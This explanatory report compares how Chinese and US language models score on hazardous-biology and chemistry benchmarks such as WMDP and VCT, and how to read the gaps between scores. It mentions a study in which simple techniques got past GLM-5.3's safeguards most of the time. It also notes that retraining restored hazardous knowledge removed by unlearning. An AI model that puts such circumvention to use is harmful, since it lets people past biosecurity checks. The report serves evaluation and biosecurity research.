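# How DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM Models Score on Biology and Chemistry Tests Compared with US Models

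## The models, the tests and how to read a difference in scores

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM are families of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, each from a different Chinese developer. Most of the releases are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. The developer can't monitor how people use downloaded copies or take them back. Governments, research institutes and rival companies have therefore tried to find out how much knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry these models contain, and how they compare with US models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The evidence is mostly test scores, and the gap between the Chinese and US models varies by type of test.

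### The developers and their releases

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiles all four developers. DeepSeek is a startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Qwen belongs to Alibaba Cloud, part of a large listed technology company that can afford to maintain models of many sizes at once. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, is a startup whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai, which makes GLM and which many sources still call by its old name, Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and has both corporate and state investors. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

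| Months | Main Chinese releases | US models of about the same months |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 – Mar 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 (26 Dec), DeepSeek-R1 (20 Jan) | OpenAI o1, o3-mini |
| Apr – Jul 2025 | Qwen3 (29 Apr), DeepSeek-R1-0528 (28 May), Kimi K2 (11 Jul), GLM-4.5 (28 Jul) | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Aug – Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 (21 Aug), GLM-4.6 (30 Sep), DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 Dec); Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking (both by early Dec) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 |
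| Jan – Jun 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (report dated 2 Feb), GLM-5 (11 Feb), Qwen3.5 (16 Feb), DeepSeek-V4 Preview (24 Apr) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Jul – Nov 2026 | Kimi K3 (Jul), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (13 Aug), GLM-5.3 (14 Aug), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (10 Sep), Kimi K3.1 Pro (24 Oct) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 |

The release dates for DeepSeek's models come from the company's own running list, DeepSeek (2025). Dates for most of the other 2025 models come from Meinhardt and colleagues, and dates for the February 2026 models come from CNAS.

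A score for "DeepSeek V3" could belong to the model of December 2024, the update of March 2025 or, if the writer is careless, V3.1, so later comparisons depend on the model's date as well as its name. Outsiders also can't always run their own copy of a model on the day it launches. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 but set 4 November for releasing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Z.ai also staggered the release of GLM-5.3, which SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) dates to 14 August.

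### Why evaluators test knowledge

The only direct way to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon would be to let someone try. The closest substitute is a trial in which people do harmless laboratory work with and without the model's help. Such trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly test what the model knows. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that evaluators do this because only question sets with automatic grading produce scores that are easy to compare across companies and over time.

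A low score is reassuring, because someone trying to grow a pathogen needs certain knowledge and has to fix experiments that fail, and a model without that knowledge cannot supply it. Ho and Berg consider a high score highly ambiguous. Sceptics point out that the work also requires a well-equipped laboratory and manual skill, which people acquire by doing experiments and which written questions can't measure. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but find neither decisive, because much practical know-how is not manual and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. They concluded in June 2025 that the existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make bioweapons, and no good grounds for ruling it out.

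Four types of test supply most of the scores. Hazard-proxy multiple-choice tests, chiefly the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), cover knowledge close to what is needed to make a weapon, but not that knowledge itself. Laboratory troubleshooting tests, usually BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA (part of the larger biology set LAB-Bench), require the model to find the error in a written procedure. The virology troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, many of them with images. Graduate science tests, such as GPQA Diamond (198 multiple-choice questions) and OpenAI's FrontierScience, measure general ability in biology, chemistry and physics and are not specifically related to weapons.

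Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it was designed to test practical know-how that is hard to find online, whereas many WMDP questions seem to them like science quiz questions. A five-point gap on VCT is therefore stronger evidence of a difference in real risk than a five-point gap on WMDP.

### Who produces the scores

Developers produce a large share of the results, especially on general science, where they have obvious reasons to want to look good. Ho and Berg argue that developers have the opposite incentive on tests of hazardous capabilities, because a worrying result brings extra safety work and friction, so a company may test or report too little. Ho and Berg would put more trust in third parties.

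The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the main US government tester of AI models. Meinhardt and colleagues cite its finding that many leading models performed differently, to varying degrees, under independent verification than their developers had reported, so self-reported scores should be read with caution. According to CNAS, by June 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models' release.

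Two Chinese organisations test both Chinese and US models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed seven areas of risk, one of which was biology and chemistry. A follow-up with the same title, published in February 2026, added experiments on deception, self-replication and autonomous AI research. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, runs a monitoring platform that turns test results into a "risk index" for each model. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reported that the highest index on record had risen 38% for biology and 17% for chemistry over one year. The GPT and Claude families consistently score low on this index although they are among the most capable models, so it must reflect safeguards as well as knowledge. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026, according to its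 newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed VCT and also tests models before release for developers, including OpenAI. US developers sometimes test their rivals' models too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) did so for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Their simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic sells the models that did better. Both this study and CAISI's September 2026 assessment of GLM-5.3 concern hacking.

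### What the Chinese developers publish themselves

In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked for evaluations of biological risk in the model cards (the documents that companies publish alongside a model) of eight AI companies. Anthropic had reported ten for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta were less thorough than OpenAI. Ho and Berg knew of no published information from DeepSeek or Alibaba in China, xAI in the United States, or Mistral in France.

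Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, ran a similar survey that included chemical risk. By then xAI had begun to report results, and its model card for Grok 4 covered WMDP, BioLP-Bench and the text-only part of VCT. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max were each marked "Not Mentioned". For Z.ai's GLM-4.6, the reviewers could record only that the final safety tests ran on the same version that the public received, not what those tests covered. Chinese developers do sometimes write about safety. DeepSeek attached a 12-page safety report to the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations, as Meinhardt and colleagues note.

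The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), used evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the picture had barely moved. All five US developers in it had published biological or chemical evaluations of their current model:

| Developer and model | What the survey found on biology and chemistry |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests by nine biology and two chemistry experts, long virology tasks, VCT, DNA-screening and sequence-design tasks |
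| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Virology and protocol troubleshooting with expert baselines, design tasks, outside tests by SecureBio and CAISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | LAB-Bench, VCT, open-ended questions, early results of a laboratory trial with people |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge, laboratory debugging and agent tasks; "high risk" before safeguards |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | WMDP, VCT (text only), protocols, cloning, chemistry |
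| DeepSeek, V4 | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Same version tested and released; no details |

Mistral's entry was as empty as DeepSeek's. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Neither the institute nor Epoch AI covered Moonshot.

Differences in law explain part of the gap. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The institute found that China had no binding national rule or standard that addressed such risks in frontier models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the high-risk capabilities but requires evaluation only for cyberattacks. The institute warns that voluntary commitments may be scarce in China partly because of what regulators there expect. A company with an empty entry may still have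 run tests.

Since June 2026 the Chinese developers have said more about risk, specifically the risk of hacking. Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying a release for that reason. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. DeepSeek advertised V4.1-Flash's results on coding, automation and cybersecurity benchmarks, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). None of these disclosures is a biology or chemistry test result. The developers may soon face pressure to publish some, because Concordia AI reported in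 September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from the combination of AI and biology.

On hazardous subjects, results for Chinese models usually come from outsiders' tests of the released model. Results for US models often include the company's own tests, which it runs with access that no outsider has.

### Expert baselines and ceilings

Many tests come with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions. This baseline depends on which expert's score is used and on conditions such as time limits and internet access, which vary between tests. For TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions on laboratory protocols, OpenAI had 12 PhD-level experts take the test and uses the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a reference point. The baseline would be lower if OpenAI used the median score, and more models would count as "above expert level".

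The expert baseline is no longer hard for the strongest models to beat, and two models that both beat it can still have very different scores. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on laboratory troubleshooting.

On a saturated test, where most strong models score near the ceiling, a small gap is weak evidence that the lower-scoring model has caught up. Ho and Berg judged that two of the three most common tests, WMDP and the LAB-Bench parts, were largely saturated by mid-2025, and that VCT was not. If a US model scores 93% on a saturated test and a Chinese model scores 92%, the two may be equally good, or the US model may be much better at harder questions that the test does not contain.

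### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose the n questions of a test are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions, and a model would get a fraction p of the whole pool right. Each question then behaves like one toss of a weighted coin. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the pool, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% on GPQA Diamond this gives √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.021, or about 2.1 points. A range of two standard errors either way, the usual 95% interval, runs from roughly 86% to 94%. One question is worth half a point, so a one-point lead comes to about two questions and means little. The formula gives these values for some of the tests in use:

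| Test | Questions | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| VCT | 322 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's open-ended version | 108 | 4.8 points | 2.9 points |

Both scores in a comparison are uncertain. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of a single score. For two models near 90% on GPQA Diamond, that is about 3.0 points, so a gap would need to be about six points to rule out luck with the usual confidence. This threshold is somewhat too strict, because both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the US model alone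 gets seven right and the Chinese model alone gets five, the US model leads by two questions, or one point. The standard error of that lead is about √12 / 198, or 1.7 points, so luck could still easily explain it.

The formula can also understate the standard error. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 protocols, and a model that misunderstands a protocol will probably miss more than one of its three. Near the expert reference score, the formula gives a standard error of 3.9 points if all 156 questions are treated as independent and 6.7 points if each protocol is counted as a single question. The true value is somewhere between the two. Averaging many runs of the same test removes the chance variation in the model's answers but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

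### Settings that move a score

The standard error also doesn't reflect how the evaluator ran the test, which can affect scores more than chance does. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 can all run with or without reasoning, through either a switch or separate variants. Figures that Meinhardt and colleagues collected show that turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 83.3% to 85.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test on which strong models get similar scores, and from 47 to 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations. The largest Qwen3 model rose from 49 to 62 on the same index. An evaluator who compares a US model with reasoning on to a Chinese model with it off can therefore find a sizeable gap that is due only to the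 setting.

Access to tools also affects scores. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a computer and a browser for its protein-design tasks. Meta ran its sensitive tests of Muse Spark without external tools and treated the result as a lower bound. On a troubleshooting question built from a published protocol, a model with web search may find the original protocol.

Scores also depend on the answer format. Random guessing earns 25% on questions with four options but almost nothing on short-answer questions. Google DeepMind reports LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, as multiple choice, while OpenAI rewrote part of ProtocolQA as 108 short-answer questions, so two ProtocolQA scores can come from quite different tests. VCT also has a text-only variant for models that cannot read images.

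Refusals make scores harder to interpret, especially on the hazard tests. Anthropic can test "helpful-only" variants of Claude, which lack the training to decline harmful requests. Outside evaluators have only the public model and may mark its refusals as wrong answers, so the score of a model with strict safeguards can understate its ability. Some evaluators publish a refusal-corrected score, which is accuracy on only the questions the model answered. This is fairer, but two models may then be scored on different questions, and if one of them declined the hardest questions, the correction inflates its score.

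## Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry

WMDP is the easiest of the hazard tests to run, because the questions are public, each has four options and a program can grade the answers. In a comparison from July 2025, DeepSeek's best model was 1.4 points behind the best US model in biology. In chemistry it was half a point behind the leader and well ahead of some other US models. These small gaps are weaker evidence of equal knowledge than they seem, mainly because nearly all strong models now get similar scores on the biology questions.

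### The construction of WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on hacking. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages of making and using a weapon, and then wrote questions about what someone would need to know to do so. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

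Publishing the most dangerous facts would itself have been dangerous, so the team aimed to write questions about knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. The biology questions fall into six categories, including virology, viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) and the history of biological weapons. The largest chemistry category, with 127 of the 408 questions, is general knowledge of the substances and their properties. The other chemistry categories follow the stages from obtaining materials to deployment.

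The team then removed any questions that specialists flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two more specialists judged each question for sensitivity, and lawyers helped check the set against US export-control rules. The first release was somewhat larger, with 1,520 biology and 412 chemistry questions, so a score from early 2024 may come from a slightly different test.

Li and colleagues warned that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the right sequence of steps.

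Results from Li and colleagues give a starting point for comparing US and Chinese models. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 82.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Yi-34B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 75.3% and 58.6%, which was 6.9 and 6.1 points lower. Li and colleagues took the one of four letters that a model rated most probable as its answer, so the model could not reason before answering. Their figures are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones from models that write out an answer.

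### Baselines from two experts per subject

Reports usually compare WMDP scores with expert baselines of 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. Sunishchal Dev and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, published both figures in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory explains in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that each figure is based on two specialists who worked without outside resources. The biologists had up to a week to answer.

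Since random guessing earns 25%, the baselines correspond to less knowledge than they seem to. Suppose that a person either knows an answer or guesses blindly among the four options. If they know a fraction k of the answers, their expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

On this simple model, the biologists knew about 47% of the answers and the chemists about 24%. Real experts can often rule out an option or two, so the true figures are probably lower. The low chemistry baseline is one reason models seem to beat chemists by such wide margins.

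Two people are also too few to represent a profession. If the two biologists had scored 55.5% and 65.5%, the mean would be 60.5%, with a standard error of 5 points. A 95% interval usually extends about 2 standard errors either side of the mean, but with only two scores it has to extend 12.7, because two scores give so little information about how much experts vary. That would be 63.5 points either way, which covers the whole scale. The baseline is best read as the result of two particular people, who each had to answer questions well outside their own speciality.

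The experts also worked from memory, and a biologist with a search engine would presumably do much better. A model that scores above 60.5% has therefore beaten what two experts could recall, which is much easier than beating experts who can look things up.

### How the Shanghai laboratory ran its tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models, three of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 21 settings. It used Inspect, an open-source testing framework from UK AISI. It set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0.5 for every model. Models without a reasoning mode could write up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), while reasoning models had no limit, and OpenAI's reasoning models ran at high effort. Each model answered each question once per setting, so a second run would have produced slightly different scores.

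The laboratory described these as low-elicitation conditions, meaning that it made little effort to get the best performance from each model. More work on the prompts might raise the scores, possibly by different amounts for different models.

The choice of models probably favoured China. The laboratory tested DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1-0528, the company's strongest models at the time. The US models included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning. The laboratory did not test the more capable o3, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although all three were available before testing ended on 10 July 2025. Alibaba was also at a disadvantage, because the laboratory used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters instead of the largest one. Kimi K2 came out the day after testing ended, and GLM-4.5 came out later that month.

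The table gives a selection of the results, as percentages of correct answers. The three tests beside WMDP concern toxicity and chemical safety.

| Model | WMDP biology | Protein toxicity | WMDP chemistry | ChemBench toxicity and safety | Molecular toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.7 | 91.0 | 71.8 | 47.6 | 54.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 87.1 | 86.7 | 75.3 | 45.8 | 60.3 |
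| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 86.3 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 78.9 | 44.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 82.2 | 69.9 | 43.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 40.9 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 84.4 | 66.7 | 77.2 | 40.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 83.4 | 86.4 | 67.2 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 83.0 | 72.2 | 64.7 | 42.8 | 58.0 |
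| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 82.9 | 80.4 | 60.3 | 38.4 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.6 | 80.8 | 64.5 | 39.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 45.5 |
| Expert baseline | 60.5 | – | 43.3 | – | – |
| Number of questions | 1,273 | 510 | 408 | 675 | 870 |

### Biology: a gap within chance

All 21 settings beat the biology baseline, and the best models finished very close together. The 1.4 points between o4-mini and R1-0528 come to about 18 questions. The standard error is 0.9 points for o4-mini's score and 1.0 for R1's, so for the difference it is

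√(0.92² + 0.96²) = 1.3 points

The gap is barely one standard error, so luck in the choice of questions could easily produce it. This calculation assumes the two models' mistakes are independent, and the more mistakes they share, the smaller the standard error becomes. o4-mini missed about 157 questions and R1 about 174. For the gap to reach two standard errors, they would have to have missed about 125 of the same questions, which is possible but would be an unusual amount of overlap.

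Reasoning made little difference to these scores, because WMDP biology questions mostly test recall. Turning reasoning on raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.8 points and Qwen3-32B's by 0.5, and the reasoning model R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than V3, which doesn't reason.

In the protein toxicity test, which is part of a set of science tests called SciKnowEval, the model must judge whether given proteins are toxic. o4-mini scored 91.0% and R1 88.4%, a gap of 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.9, so this gap could also be chance. But reasoning made a large difference on this test. Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models, scored 84.7% with reasoning and 47.1% without it. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, as the laboratory's description suggests, the lower score is no better than random guessing.

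The size of the gap on the protein toxicity test depends on which models are compared. R1, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored within about two points of each other. Among models without reasoning, GPT-4o beat DeepSeek-V3 by 15.5 points, or nearly six standard errors. By the release of R1-0528, DeepSeek no longer trailed the US models in the comparison on this test.

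### Chemistry: a different order

In chemistry, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 79.4%, followed by R1 with 78.9% and V3 with 77.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.3%, and o4-mini, which came first in biology, scored 71.8%. Gemini and R1 were two questions apart, so the best US and Chinese models did about equally well.

R1's lead of 7.1 points over o4-mini, or 29 of the 408 questions, is harder to attribute to chance. The two scores have standard errors of 2.0 and 2.2 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of 3.0 points, and the lead is about 2.4 times that. If the two models had equal knowledge, a gap at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time.

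The 2% figure applies to a pair of models chosen in advance. The 21 settings form 210 possible pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, about ten pairs would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. R1 probably did know more of the answers than o4-mini, but the evidence is weaker than the 2% suggests.

Refusals, which normally count as wrong answers, may explain part of the gap. They would explain all of R1's lead only if o4-mini had declined about 9% of the chemistry questions. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.7% in chemistry, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3%. The newer model also scored lower in biology. Stricter safeguards are one plausible cause, since the newer model is unlikely to have less knowledge of chemistry. If safeguards are the cause, its score understates that knowledge.

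The other two chemistry tests do not consistently show DeepSeek ahead. ChemBench is a broad set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, of which the laboratory used the 675 multiple-choice ones on toxicity and safety. On these, o4-mini beat R1 by 2.7 points, which is one standard error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off came first with 47.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the leader on WMDP chemistry, scored only 40.9%.

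On the molecular toxicity test, also from SciKnowEval, R1 beat o4-mini by 7.2 points, about three standard errors. But Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, even though it is an older US model without reasoning and did much worse than R1 and o4-mini on most of the other tests. The test is therefore weak evidence for ranking countries, because either it measures something other than general knowledge of chemistry or its scores depend heavily on how a model happens to respond to the format.

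The chemistry gap between R1 and Qwen3-32B is less likely to be due to chance than the one between R1 and o4-mini. R1 beat Qwen3-32B by 11.7 points on WMDP chemistry, nearly four standard errors, but by only 2.9 points on biology. Size may explain R1's lead, since it is a far larger model, with 685 billion parameters, and larger models generally retain more facts. DeepSeek's chemistry score doesn't represent Chinese models in general.

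### Meta's comparison of open-weight models

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a second set of WMDP scores. Before releasing the weights of Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, Meta wanted to know whether the release would add to the risk from models that people could already download. It therefore tested Code World Model alongside three of those models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick.

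Meta used the settings that each developer recommended, allowed long answers and averaged over repeated runs. It calculated 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws the test's questions at random many times, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average score varies. The last two columns come from Meta's private BioKnowledge Proxy, which tests practical laboratory knowledge using organisms that resemble dangerous ones but are less harmful.

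| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Private test, one correct answer | Private test, several correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 | 71.8 ± 6.0 | 40.7 ± 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 | 76.5 ± 5.3 | 42.2 ± 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 | 71.1 ± 6.2 | 35.2 ± 8.8 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 | 69.5 ± 5.5 | 28.7 ± 7.5 |

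Meta's intervals closely match those from the coin-toss formula. For Qwen3-Coder's chemistry score, for example, the formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an interval of 4.6 points either way, the same as Meta's. This is some evidence that the formula also works for the Shanghai scores, which came without intervals.

Qwen3-Coder scored lower than both established US models on WMDP. It trailed gpt-oss-120b by 3.1 points in biology and 7.4 in chemistry, each a little over two standard errors, and trailed Llama 4 Maverick by 10.6 points in chemistry. Refusals didn't cause this, since Meta saw none from Qwen3-Coder on WMDP. Because gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, correcting for refusals would slightly widen its lead.

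The comparison is not entirely fair to Alibaba, because Qwen3-Coder is a programming model without a reasoning mode, while gpt-oss-120b ran with reasoning at its highest level. In the Shanghai results, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's chemistry score by 6.9 points, almost as much as gpt-oss-120b's lead over Qwen3-Coder. However, Llama 4 Maverick also ran without reasoning and had the highest chemistry score.

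Meta's results and the Shanghai figures together suggest that Qwen models are relatively weak in chemistry. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, fifteen times as many as Qwen3-32B, yet scored about the same, so size alone is unlikely to explain why Qwen is behind DeepSeek. Training data could be the reason, but neither report tested that. The two reports have no model in common, and differences of a few points between them could come from how the tests were set up.

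Meta judged that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to increase biological or chemical risk, because the model generally scored no higher than the others. Meta's case for releasing the weights therefore rested partly on a Chinese model's scores. By this reasoning, each strong open-weight release, whether Chinese or American, makes the next one easier to justify.

### Missing scores for Kimi, GLM and later models

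Neither report has a WMDP score for any Kimi or GLM model, or for DeepSeek's models after R1-0528. The Shanghai laboratory added Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 in its February 2026 follow-up but didn't rerun the biology and chemistry tests. The Future of Life Institute also found no such scores from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai in its survey.

At least one US developer, xAI, still uses the WMDP test. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the model card for Grok 4.6 both have a section on it. These results can't extend the comparison past 2025 without matching scores for Chinese models from the same months.

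The lack of newer scores matters little for biology, because a 2026 DeepSeek or Kimi model would very probably score in the high eighties, as would its US rivals. New chemistry scores would be more useful, because the strong models' scores still differed by more than ten points in 2025, and Qwen in particular had room to improve.

### Does a small gap on WMDP mean anything?

One good reason to doubt it is saturation. Seven of the 21 Shanghai settings scored between 85% and 88% in biology, as did two of Meta's four models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) ran 27 models from several developers ten times each on eight biology tests and found signs of saturation on WMDP's biology questions. Scores seem to level off somewhat below 90%, perhaps because some of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

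Models of very different ability can get similar scores on a multiple-choice test. o4-mini beat R1 by 1.4 points and GPT-4o by 2.2 points on WMDP biology, but in the same report it scored more than twice as high as either model on BioLP-Bench, which has no answer options.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this problem with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. Dev, whose earlier work supplied the WMDP baselines, is one of the co-authors. In a common version of the method, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

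P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information that the answer gives about the model's ability is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of being right, where P(1 − P) is 0.25. When the model has a 98% chance it is only about 0.02, so it takes nearly thirteen such questions to give as much information as one that the model finds evenly balanced.

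Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology tests are no longer informative. Recent models have made most of their gains on the harder tasks that still are, including some that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An average over the whole test makes differences on these harder tasks look smaller. If two models both answer the same 80% of questions correctly, a 1.4-point gap overall means a 7-point gap on the remaining 20%.

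Contamination may also have inflated the scores. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so any model with later training data may have seen the questions and answers. A model that had memorised the answers would score highly without having the knowledge. The Shanghai and Meta results don't show whether Chinese models benefited from this more than US ones.

Meta's private questions are not on the web, so they provide a partial check for memorisation. If memorisation had inflated Qwen3-Coder's WMDP score more than its rivals' scores, the model should be further behind them on the private questions. On those with one correct answer, it was 5.4 points behind gpt-oss-120b, compared with 3.1 points on WMDP biology, but almost level with Llama 4 Maverick. The private part has only 200 questions, and the 95% interval on the 5.4-point gap is about 8 points either way, so this check is too imprecise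 to show whether memorisation helped Qwen3-Coder more than its rivals.

The private test is more useful as evidence of how question format affects scores. All four models scored around 70% or more when only one option was correct. On another 100 questions, where several options could be correct, no model scored above 43%. Those questions may also have been harder in other ways, but much of a high multiple-choice score probably depends on picking one plausible option from a short list.

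This is close to Ho and Berg's complaint that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. Someone in a laboratory has no list of options and may not know which question to ask. Active Site, a research group, ran a trial in which novices did biology experiments either with language models or with the internet alone. Its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, described a considerable gap between what computer-based tests had suggested and what models achieved in the laboratory in mid-2025. Many experts had predicted that the models would help more. The full paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), notes that researchers have rarely studied whether high test scores lead to better laboratory work.

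These objections count against using WMDP to rank strong models, but much less against using it to measure how widespread this knowledge has become. Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer, scored 73.5% in biology. On the know-or-guess model, it knew about 65% of the answers. None of the Chinese open-weight models tested got a reassuringly low score. Whether R1 is one point behind o4-mini or level with it makes little practical difference to someone who wants this kind of information.

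Li and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the WMDP biology set mostly contain information that a person with little skill could find through routine online sources, which is one reason they felt able to publish it. A model that answers these questions correctly may therefore save a determined person time without giving them new information. However, Li and colleagues have some evidence that WMDP scores track more dangerous knowledge. When they trained a model to unlearn the kind of material that WMDP covers, it also did worse on a private set of especially hazardous biology questions.

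The same experiments suggest that developers could lower these scores. Li and colleagues used a method called unlearning, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text and is meant to leave its other processing intact. It cut Yi-34B's WMDP biology score from 75.3% to 30.7%, close to guessing, while lowering its score on a broad knowledge test by only 2 points. The losses were concentrated in related subjects. The model's score on ordinary virology questions fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, so it would have been useless to a virology student.

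Unlearning is also less dependable for open-weight models, which include most Chinese releases. Li and colleagues retrained a model on text about hacking after unlearning had removed its knowledge of the subject, and the knowledge came back. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can attempt the same thing, so a low WMDP score at release would not show how much hazardous knowledge a user could restore later.

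## Laboratory protocols, sequences and cloning

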